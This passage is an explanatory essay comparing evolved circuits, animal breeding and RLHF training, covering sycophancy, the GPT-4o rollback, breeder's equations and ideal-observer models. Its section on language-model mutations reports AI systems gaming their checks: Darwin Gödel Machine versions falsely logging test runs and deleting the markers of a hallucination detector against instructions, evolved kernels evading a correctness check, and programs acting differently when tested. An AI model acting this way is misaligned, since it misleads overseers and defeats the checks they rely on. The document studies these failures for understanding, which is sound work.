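In 1997 Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them together. This was meant to stop circuits from depending on one chip at one temperature.

Suppose that one circuit relies on the delays of a particular chip and scores 5 there, but only 2 on each of nine others. A second circuit doesn't depend on those delays and scores 4.5 on all ten. A genetic algorithm that tests circuits only on the first chip will favor the first circuit. One that averages scores over all ten chips will favor the second, by 4.5 to 2.3. Averaging doesn't add any engineering principles to the algorithm, but it limits what the algorithm can exploit to properties the ten chips share. These include the behavior of logic gates, which the manufacturer guarantees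 on every chip.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, returned to the two tones with this aim. They tested circuits under a range of operating conditions and supplied a steady 6 MHz clock signal that a circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used it. A digital simulation, which treats every cell as a logic gate, behaved exactly like the real circuit, whereas the simulation of the earlier circuit had never worked.

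The improvement can't be credited to the varied conditions alone, because the new circuit also had a clock. But the two changes probably worked together. A circuit's own delays change with temperature, which makes them an unreliable measure of time when temperatures vary, and the clock provided a stable one.

An engineer could again apply the design stance to this circuit's individual gates and predict the output by following the logic. But nobody had a simple account of what larger groups of gates were for. The simulation showed many brief signals that a human designer would probably have avoided, and Thompson suspected that evolution had found digital circuits outside the range people normally consider.

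Varied conditions can also remove accidental patterns from data. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored nearly everything about the objects. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the one before. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

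Varying the conditions did not solve Ofria's problem. Random inputs stopped his programs from recognizing the test, but a program could still gain by being slow in the test and fast afterwards. Varying the conditions removes only advantages that depend on particular conditions, so an advantage remains if the score itself rewards the wrong thing. Engineers also cannot vary a condition they haven't thought of, and Thompson warned that he could not expose circuits to every combination of the conditions he had thought of.

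### Chips that machine learning designs

Engineers now use machine learning to help design commercial chips. In 2021 researchers at Google described a reinforcement learning system that decides where to place the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory units. The system earned rewards for layouts with low estimated wire length and congestion. These estimates are quick to calculate and stand in for the finished chip's speed and power use. Other researchers have disputed whether the system's layouts are better than those of existing software.

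Such layouts are only partly comparable to Thompson's circuit, in which nobody had decided what any cell was for. People specified what each of Google's blocks does and which others it connects to, so an engineer can still predict the chip's calculations from that specification. The layout may be puzzling because nobody can say why a memory unit is in one corner and not another.

Wireless chips from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton are closer to Thompson's case. The group uses a neural network to help generate the metal structures that guide radio signals, starting from the signal behavior they want. The resulting shapes look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. Engineers check a structure by simulating its electromagnetic fields or by building and measuring it. In Dennett's terms, they know the purpose of the whole and use the physical stance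 to find out whether the structure achieves it, but they have no account of what each piece of metal contributes.

### Language models that write the mutations

GenProg changed programs mostly at random. In newer systems, a language model proposes the changes, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. The test can be as easy to exploit as GenProg's.

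In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved programs for graphics processors, and said some were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary versions. Outside programmers tested the code and found that one of the programs it had called faster was slower. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in the testing code had let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. The company had taken a high speed score as evidence of a fast program, but the score was meaningful only for programs that did the calculation.

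A few months later, researchers from Sakana and the University of British Columbia described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that rewrites its own code. One of them, Jeff Clune, had helped organize the 2018 collection of stories about digital evolution. Versions of the assistant that did better on programming tests became the ancestors of later versions. Some versions falsely recorded that they had run tests on their code.

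The researchers tried to evolve an assistant that didn't invent tool outputs. They used markers to detect invented outputs, and rewarded versions that had fewer of them detected. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. It still invented outputs, but the detector could no longer find them.

This resembles the program that deleted the files of correct answers, except that a language model wrote the change. A random edit has no reason behind it until selection preserves its effects. A language model can describe how a test works and propose a change that defeats it, so in some cases the model may have represented the reason before the change was tested, and the reason would not be free-floating. The score would be the same either way. The researchers had a record of every version and its ancestors, so they could at least find the edit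 that removed the markers and read what the model wrote when it made it.

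## Does Darwin's account of breeding fit training on human feedback?

Formulas and automatic tests scored the circuits and programs in those experiments, but chat models are trained partly by people, who compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. People have changed animals for thousands of years by breeding the ones they preferred, often without intending to change the breed. Charles Darwin began his case for natural selection with what breeders had achieved.

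### Breeding with and without a plan

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin distinguished two kinds of selection by people. One is *methodical selection*, in which the breeder has a goal for the breed. Darwin quoted the pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright, who used to say he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for a head and beak.

*Unconscious selection* needs no such goal. A man who keeps pointers tries to own good dogs and breeds from his best ones. He doesn't expect to alter the breed, but over many generations such choices do. Darwin's example was two flocks of Leicester sheep, which Mr. Buckley and Mr. Burgess had bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years without crossing them with other sheep. The flocks had come to look like different varieties. In his 1868 book on domestication, Darwin acknowledged that the two kinds of selection blend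 into each other.

Darwin also noticed that some traits vary together, which he called correlated variation. White cats with blue eyes, for instance, are generally deaf. He concluded that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal without meaning to.

Dennett arranged these cases in a series that runs from natural selection through unconscious and methodical selection to genetic engineering, where somebody plans the change itself. The further along the series a feature arose, the more likely somebody had the reason for it in mind. The owner of the pointers is an intermediate case, because he has a reason for keeping a particular dog, but the reason pointers came to differ from their ancestors is largely free-floating.

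### From two answers to a changed model

Training on human feedback also starts with a choice between individuals. A developer has the model write two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

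Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If raters choose A 73 times out of 100, the formula fits when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10.

The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a formula that earlier researchers had found for the ideal result of this compromise (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If the old model gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, the new one gives it

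$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high rewards, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, a reward that is 1 higher multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7. The odds of finding an egg-ejecting cuckoo doubled every generation by the same calculation, with survival rates in place of $e^{\beta r}$. Real training algorithms only approximate this formula.

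Some of these steps are methodical, because developers have a goal for the model when they write instructions for raters and choose rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the company's considerations: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written guidelines, and whether users like them.

A rater who follows the instructions carries out the developers' plan. But she may also prefer an answer because it is friendly or agrees with her, and to that extent the selection is unconscious. A ChatGPT user who clicks "thumbs up" is closest to Darwin's man with the pointers, since the user likes the answer and probably isn't thinking about future models.

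The formula used to train the reward model treats all these choices alike, whether they followed the instructions or the rater's taste. Developers intend the final update to change the model, but it increases whatever qualities the reward model scores highly, including ones that nobody planned to reward.

### How quickly foxes became tame

Breeders can estimate how far one round of selection will move a trait:

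$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the chosen parents' average for the trait minus the whole population's average. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on through their genes, and $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average.

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports on forty years of this work. The researchers did not train the foxes, so that any change would be genetic. They offered each pup food by hand, tried to stroke it, and later scored it for tameness. In the 1990s they bred at most 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females.

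Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter. If tameness follows a bell curve and only the tamest foxes breed, fathers are about 2.1 standard deviations above average and mothers about 1.4, so $S$ is about 1.7. The equation predicts a gain of 0.35 × 1.7, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

The foxes did become much tamer. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of pups belonged to the "domesticated elite", which whimpered for attention and licked experimenters like dogs. The share rose to 35 percent by the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations. But the foxes changed more slowly than the equation suggests. On a bell curve of constant width, going from 18 to 35 percent takes a shift of only about half a standard deviation, while the equation predicts a shift of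 about six standard deviations over ten generations.

Several things could explain the gap. The heritability estimate came from a different measure of behavior in the early 1960s, selection may have been weaker at first, and the researchers brought in outside foxes to avoid inbreeding. The equation estimates the change over one generation, and anyone who multiplies its result by ten assumes that neither the heritability nor the selection changes.

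### White patches and curled tails

Selection on one trait can also move another, which biologists call a correlated response. If $X$ is the selected trait, the change in another trait $Y$ is

$$R_Y = b\,R_X$$

where $b$ is the average genetic difference in $Y$ that goes with one unit of genetic difference in $X$. If genes that make foxes one unit tamer also curl their tails by 0.2 units, a gain of 0.6 in tameness brings 0.12 in curl. If $b$ is zero, selection for tameness leaves tails alone, though they may still change by chance.

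Belyaev's foxes became famous for what looked like correlated responses. From the eighth to the tenth generation, Trut's group saw white patches, then floppy ears and rolled tails. Dogs, pigs and other domestic animals have similar features, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev believed that selection for tameness had altered genes that regulate hormones and early development, with effects throughout the body. Trut noted that the new traits remained fairly rare, with frequencies ranging from a few foxes per hundred to a few per 10,000.

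*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which had bred them since the 1880s. Some Canadian foxes already had white patches, which the farmers had deliberately selected for, and a few had floppy ears. A 1922 photograph shows a farmer holding a calm fox in his arms.

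Lord's group proposed three requirements for a trait to count as a result of selection for tameness. It must appear, or quickly become more common, when selection begins. It must be more frequent in the selected population than in an unselected one. And within the selected population, tamer individuals must be more likely to have it.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Seen on Canadian farms? |
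|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamer foxes in the selected group were the ones with these traits. They argued that in such small populations, even the large differences could be due to chance. The tame foxes' longer breeding season may be a direct result of their reduced fear, since chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity.

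Kistner, Zink and colleagues compared 73 fox skulls in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021). The tame and unselected farm foxes differed little in skull shape, but each group differed from wild foxes more than twice as much as from the other. The cause of most of the change had therefore acted on both farmed groups, perhaps before Belyaev's experiment began.

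The dispute continues. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Trut rejects the claim that the traits were already in the population. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (Wright and colleagues, 2020) calls the three requirements too restrictive. *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and Karlsson) replies that the evidence is weak even under a looser definition, because tameness is the only trait that all domestic animals share, and they share it by definition. On the other side, *The domestication of the larynx* points out that wild-caught rats selected for tameness also showed unselected changes in physiology and brain chemistry.

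The challenge does not refute correlated response as a mechanism, but it shows how easily people can see a correlated response where there may be none. A trait that nobody selected for may predate the selection or may have spread by chance. Developers who find an unexpected habit in a chat model after training need to rule out the same explanations.

### The best of sixteen answers

Suppose a model's answers to one question vary independently in accuracy and flattery, each with a standard deviation of 1. A rater reads 16 answers, gives each a score equal to the sum of its accuracy and flattery, and picks the one with the highest score.

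On average, the largest of 16 values from a bell curve is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score is the sum of accuracy and flattery and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean. Accuracy and flattery contribute equally to the variation in the score, so each accounts for half of the gain. The chosen answer is therefore, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in both accuracy and flattery.

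The rater may care much less about flattery than about accuracy. If flattery counts $k$ times as much as accuracy, the gain in accuracy is $1.77/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ and the gain in flattery is $k$ times that.

| Weight on flattery | Gain in accuracy | Gain in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With a weight of 0.25, she loses only 3 percent of the possible gain in accuracy. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the chosen answers would see almost nothing wrong, although the answers would be noticeably more flattering than before.

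Picking the best of 16 answers does not change the model, so the resulting gains in accuracy and flattery correspond to $S$ in the breeder's equation. Training is needed to carry them over to the model's later answers. Under the ideal formula with equal weights, training raises average accuracy and average flattery by exactly $\beta$ each, so $\beta = 1.25$ gives the average answer the same gains as picking the best of 16.

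In this example, flattery varied independently of accuracy and the rater rewarded it directly, so it is not a correlated response. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* flattery, even if the developer wanted only accuracy. A rater who scored only accuracy could still produce a more flattering model if the more accurate answers tended to be more flattering, but this would only be selection *of* flattery. With a correlation of 0.3, the answer she chose from 16 would average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in flattery.

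The model flatters more in both cases, but the remedies differ. If flattery is a by-product, the developer can collect blunt answers that are accurate and flattering ones that are wrong, so that flattery no longer goes with accuracy. If raters reward flattery itself, those answers won't help unless the raters also change how they choose.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users *sycophancy*. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined raters' preferences in training data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This suggests selection for agreement itself, although some quality they did not control for could be responsible.

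Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models with questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model by asking "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. The reward models favored correction on most questions, so human feedback does not always teach flattery.

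The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several answers from a chat model. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward models favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after training on human feedback than before it.

Their explanation is close to a formula from the study of evolution. For weak training, the change in any trait $g$ of the answers is approximately

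$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

The covariance measures whether, among the answers the model already gives, those with more of the trait get higher rewards. If $g$ is 1 when an answer agrees with the user and 0 when it doesn't, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward, where $p$ is the share of answers that agree. With the same reward gap, a model that agrees half the time changes about 25 times as much as one that agrees one time in a hundred. Breeders face the same limit, because selection can change a trait only a little when the trait hardly varies.

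Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99 percent have a reward of 0, and the other 1 percent, which are unusually charming, have a reward of 6. The average reward for agreeing answers is only 0.06, so weak training makes them rarer. At $\beta = 1$, however, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is about 5.0 for agreeing answers, mostly because of the charming ones, and 2.7 for corrections, so agreement becomes more common.

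Sycophancy meets Lord's requirements better than the foxes' ears do. It was more frequent after training on feedback, and the reward models gave higher scores to agreeing answers on the same questions where selection increased agreement. Its onset is harder to establish because the model already agreed with some mistaken users before this training. The developers, like the breeders of tame foxes, worked with existing variation.

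### A chatbot that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its account of the episode, OpenAI said that such feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

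A small change in the balance between two rewards can be enough. Suppose that the main reward is accuracy minus 0.3 times flattery, and the reward from clicks is flattery alone. If developers add the clicks with a weight of 0.2, flattery still counts slightly against an answer. At 0.4 it counts slightly in its favor, and training starts to increase it. (These weights are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real ones.)

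Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. This trial was a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured what users like. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Their judgment was closer to methodical selection because they knew OpenAI's guidelines for how a model should behave, but the company gave more weight to the users.

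Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. They did not test this. If they are right, clicks are an especially risky reward, because the people who click on ChatGPT's answers are usually the ones who asked the questions.

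The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and did not report training the same model without the clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A few days before that explanation, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said that trying to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects", which makes flattery sound like a by-product. The later account suggests that the clicks rewarded agreement directly.

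### Where the comparison misleads

A breeder has to choose among the animals that exist. Developers also start from answers the model has written, but they use gradient descent to compute how to change the weights so that good answers become more likely, rather than picking out a lucky variant of the model. They still lack complete control because the reward usually applies to a whole answer. If a correct answer opens with a compliment, the update makes the compliment more likely too. Over many answers, the effects on compliments cancel out only if compliments are no more common in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones.

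The change can also spread beyond the questions that raters saw, since the same weights produce the model's answers to every other question.

A larger difference is that a breeder looks at the animals in each generation, whereas a reward model scores answers that the rater never sees. The model learned from her past choices, so it may give the wrong score to answers unlike any she has read. Suppose that each reward is the sum of accuracy, flattery and an error, all independent and equally variable. The answer with the highest reward out of 16 is then, on average, only 1.02 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy, and the same in flattery and error. The reward model therefore gives it a score of about 3.1, while the rater would have given it about 2.

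A breeder who misjudges a fox one year will probably make different mistakes the next, and her mistakes tend to average out. A fixed reward model gives the same wrong score to the same answer every time. Training can therefore select for whatever in an answer causes the error, just as it selects for accuracy, and the resulting model may have habits that no rater liked.

Shapira and colleagues propose to counter sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the example with the charming answers, at $\beta = 1$, a penalty of about 0.6 would be just enough to keep agreement from increasing. But a program would have to recognize agreement during training, and agreement can be as subtle as leaving out an objection. If the program misses such answers, they won't be penalized, and training will favor them over open agreement.

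## When can behavior be predicted from the task alone?

If we can calculate the best solution to a task, and evolution, practice or training has brought a performer close to that solution, we can predict the performer's behavior without knowing anything about its parts. We can calculate the best solution for some simpler tasks, but not for replying to a user with a mistaken belief, because nobody has defined precisely enough what makes a reply good.

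### The best anyone could do

Psychologists call the best possible performer of a task, given the available information, an *ideal observer*. It is a calculation rather than a person or a machine. An ideal observer judging a height in fog will still make errors, because the fog removes some of the information.

Suppose a woman judges the height of a small ridge by looking at it and feeling it. Her errors by sight have a standard deviation of 1 millimeter and her errors by touch 2 millimeters. The two kinds of error are independent, and neither sense is biased. If she gives sight a weight of $w$ and touch a weight of $1-w$, the variance of her combined estimate (the square of its standard deviation) is

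$$w^2 \cdot 1^2 + (1-w)^2 \cdot 2^2$$

If she only looks, $w$ is 1 and the variance is 1. A simple average of the two senses has a variance of 1.25, so she would do better to keep her hands in her pockets. The lowest possible variance is 0.8, which she reaches by giving sight a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. In general, the best weights are proportional to one divided by each sense's variance:

$$w_{\text{sight}} = \frac{1/1^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = 0.8$$

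If the ridge looks 56 millimeters high and feels 51, her best estimate is 55.

To compare a real person with this ideal, a researcher measures each sense separately and then tests both together. A person whose combined estimates had a variance of 1 would be using 80 percent as much information as the ideal observer.

### A ridge that looks taller than it feels

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, ran this test. Observers saw a ridge through stereo glasses and felt it through devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb. The ridge was virtual, so the researchers could make it look taller than it felt. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots that formed the image. On each trial, observers said which of two ridges was taller.

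The experimenters measured how much taller a ridge had to be before observers picked it as the taller one 84 percent of the time. This threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the observer's estimate, so the thresholds for each sense alone are enough to predict the threshold for both together. The table gives thresholds as percentages of the ridge's height. The last two columns are calculated from the formula, and in the middle row the two senses are equally reliable.

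| Noise in the image | Sight alone | Touch alone | Best weight for sight | Best threshold with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8.5 | 0.82 | 3.6 |
| Enough to equal touch | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Maximum | 20 | 8.5 | 0.15 | 7.8 |

If a ridge looks 58 millimeters high and feels 52, an ideal observer would judge it to be about 57 without visual noise and about 53 with maximum noise. Ernst and Banks found that people's judgments shifted from sight toward touch much as predicted, and that their thresholds when using both senses were also close to the prediction.

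The same rule could explain some older results that seemed to conflict. When people hold a square while seeing it through a lens that makes it look rectangular, they perceive a rectangle, but when they judge how rough a surface is, they rely on sight and touch about equally. If people rely more on whichever sense is more precise for the task, neither has to be dominant by nature.

The experiment has limits. Its acknowledgments list only four observers, though Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, later studied the same question for shape instead of size. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11 percent, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might disregard one of the senses if the conflict were larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the near-optimal results came from trials in which people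 saw and felt the object in the same place. When the locations differ, the hand may be feeling a different object, and averaging would no longer be best.

A successful prediction of this kind does not identify the mechanism. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers' weights had to change within the second that each ridge was present. Their brains might have calculated the variances. Ernst and Banks suggested a simpler possibility, in which the brain multiplies the responses of two groups of neurons, one for sight and one for touch. A blurry image produces a spread-out response, which has less influence on the product without any neuron computing a weight.

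### Anderson's six steps

In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), the psychologist John Anderson turned this way of reasoning into a general method, which he called *rational analysis*. It has six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the mental process.
2. Describe the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the best behavior given the first three steps.
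5. Compare that behavior with what people do.
6. If the two disagree, revise the assumptions and start again.

The biologist who worked out why a bird lays four eggs followed almost the same steps.

Anderson's best-known application was to forgetting. If searching memory takes effort, a well-designed memory should make the items its owner is most likely to need the easiest to retrieve. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Lael Schooler estimated how the need for a piece of information changes over time by tracking words in New York Times headlines, words parents said to young children, and the people who sent Anderson e-mail. In all three, the longer an item had been absent, the less likely it was to appear again, and this likelihood fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

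The decline roughly followed a power law. Under a simple power law, the odds of a word returning halve whenever the time since its last use doubles, so they halve between day 1 and day 2 and also between day 30 and day 60. People's forgetting in laboratory experiments has a similar shape. Words that had appeared often were also more likely to return, just as people are more likely to remember what they have practiced often.

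Anderson and Schooler did not predict anything new about the forgetting curve, because psychologists had known its shape for a century. But they measured the environment separately, using data that included New York Times headlines, which no psychologist could have adjusted to fit a theory of memory.

### When thinking has a price

People often fall short of ideal observers. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, note that in many areas ideal-observer models match human behavior only after researchers add limits, such as noisy senses, a small memory or approximate reasoning. Anderson's third step allows such limits, but as few as possible. *Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, includes them in the definition of the problem. Researchers using it look for the mental procedure with the highest expected benefit after subtracting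 a penalty for the time and computation it uses.

Suppose a man has to choose between two answers. He can recall relevant cases one at a time, and each points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. He goes with the majority. A right answer is worth 1 point, and recalling each case takes time.

| Cases recalled | Chance of being right | Net value if each costs 0.03 | Net value if each costs 0.05 |
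|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.69 | 0.59 |

When recalling a case takes less time, recalling three is best, though only slightly better than five. When it takes more time, he should recall one case and answer, although he will be wrong 30 percent of the time. An observer who ignored the time spent recalling cases would call this careless. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues argued that because each sample takes time, people often use their time best by basing decisions on very few samples.

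The table also shows that the theory fits whatever a man does unless the researcher measures the value of his time independently. If he stops after one case, she can say his time was worth 0.05 points per case, and if he stops after three, she can say it was worth 0.03.

### Just-so stories about the mind

Most rational analyses of perception and reasoning are Bayesian, meaning they combine the evidence with a *prior*, the probabilities the observer held beforehand. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected that many of these models leave out mental mechanisms and use priors that nobody has checked against the environment. They compared such work to behaviorism, which also ignored what happens inside the head, and to the adaptationism that Gould and Lewontin had attacked in biology.

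Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that researchers can choose the prior, the description of the evidence and the penalties for error after seeing the data, and that with so many choices a model can fit almost any result. They also argued that researchers rarely test Bayesian models against simpler rules that might fit just as well.

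If two boxes weigh the same but one is smaller, the smaller one feels heavier. Large things usually weigh more, so an observer who combined that prior with the sensation of lifting should find the larger box heavier. For years psychologists called the illusion anti-Bayesian. In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams published a Bayesian model that produces it, using priors about how the densities of two objects compare. A critic could object that the theory was given new priors after the result contradicted its first prediction. But Peters and colleagues had earlier measured everyday objects and found that among manufactured things light enough to lift, the smaller ones do tend to be denser, which gives the new priors some support independent of the illusion.

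Defenders of Bayesian models published replies to both papers. Nick Chater and colleagues argued in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists* that hardly anyone held the extreme view Jones and Love described, and that many Bayesian researchers already studied mechanisms. Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models. They argued that the framework can't be false in the way a single model can, but that researchers do test the individual models.

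This reply is reasonable, but if the framework is compatible with nearly any behavior, we can predict very little from knowing that someone behaves optimally in some sense. To predict what they will do, we need a particular model with its prior and costs already specified.

### What makes a prediction risky

A prediction is risky if it would probably turn out false were the theory behind it false. Ernst and Banks made a risky prediction because they measured each sense separately beforehand, which left no numbers in the formula to adjust. The risk varied across conditions, though. Without noise in the image, an observer who ignored touch would have had a threshold of 4 percent and the ideal observer 3.6 percent, a difference an experiment could easily miss. When the senses are equally reliable, the thresholds are 8.5 and 6.0 percent, so a simpler rule would be easiest to rule out in that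 condition.

A failed prediction rarely shows which assumption was wrong, because a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, and its defenders can always blame one of those. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* for research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, they judge a research program by whether its revisions lead to new predictions that come true. Astronomers twice kept Newton's laws by proposing an unseen planet. Both proposals were equally convenient, and only searching for the planets showed which one was right. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers worked out where the unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet they named Vulcan, but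 nobody ever found it.

### Coins, levers and a known best answer

Trained networks make better test cases than people in one respect. Researchers choose the objective and the training data, so they don't have to guess the goals or the environment. If the task is simple enough, they can calculate the optimum before training starts.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, did this for 14 tasks. They used recurrent networks, which take inputs one at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. In one task, a program picked a coin with an unknown bias and tossed it 20 times, and the network gave a probability of heads before each toss. The program then picked another coin. No single bias was right for every coin, so training favored networks that could adjust to each new one. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning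 to learn.

If every bias is equally common, the best probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

After three heads in a row, the predicted chance of another head is 80 percent. In another version of the task, most coins favored tails, and the formula was $(h+1)/(n+6)$, which gives only 44 percent after the same three heads. Someone who knew only that the network was trained to predict coin tosses could not have chosen between these answers, because the best prediction also depends on the training data.

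In four of the tasks, the network had to choose repeatedly between two levers that gave rewards at unknown rates. The best strategy is to sometimes try the lever that looks worse, in case its poor results so far were due to chance.

The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained behaved almost exactly like the optimal solutions on all 14 tasks. Separate training runs differed early on but ended with the same behavior. In the examples they show, the match continues for 30 steps, although training episodes lasted only 20.

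A prediction from the task alone was right about the networks' outputs but would have been partly wrong about their memory. An ideal predictor only needs to count heads and tails, so its memory is the same after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The researchers trained a second network to translate between the trained network's memory and the ideal predictor's. Translating into the ideal predictor's memory worked well, but translating the other way sometimes led to wrong outputs. The researchers suspect that the trained networks kept details they didn't need, such as the order of the tosses, because nothing in training penalized this.

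The outputs also fell short when a network lacked the capacity for the best solution. Mikulik and colleagues trained memoryless networks that received only the most recent observations, and those with short windows did much worse. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times and then tails five times. If every bias is equally common, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 16/22, or 73 percent. For a network that receives only the last five tosses, the best estimate is 1/7, or 14 percent. That answer is optimal for a five-toss window, so predicting it requires knowing the network's architecture as well as its task.

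A small change to the objective can also change which behavior is optimal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that ordinary meta-training produces agents that optimize only for average reward. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds an unknown mixture. If such an agent had no reason to expect one color over the other, it would be indifferent between betting on red from either urn. Most people prefer the urn with the known mixture. The paper describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to risk and to missing knowledge in similar ways.

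### What a good predictor has to keep

The coin example suggests that the task might also predict what a network represents. The counts of heads and tails are a *predictive sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that predicts the next observation as well as the whole past does. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) reasoned in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that a perfect next-token predictor must keep such a summary in its embedding, the list of numbers from which its last layers compute the prediction. They tested this on small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

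In one experiment, a hidden process moved among four states and emitted one of 64 symbols at each step. To predict the next symbol, a network needs only the probability that the process will be in each state. The researchers trained a simple linear readout, called a probe, to recover these probabilities from the network's embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and it identified the right state 90.8 percent of the time. For a different quantity, the state in the single most likely history of the process, the probe was right only 59.8 percent of the time. Part of this gap is expected, because the most likely history depends on symbols the network had not yet seen. Using the embedding from one symbol later, the probe reached 80.8 percent.

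In a harder test, the network received points scattered inside one of 784 possible rectangles. With rectangles built from equal units, a probe identified the right one 87.3 percent of the time after 20 points and 99.5 percent after 50. With unequal units, the figures dropped to 66 and 88.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the summary becomes harder to recover as the task gets harder, but their theory, which assumes a perfect predictor, doesn't quantify this effect. In the published version, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to the mixture of topics in a text and find it in large language models too.

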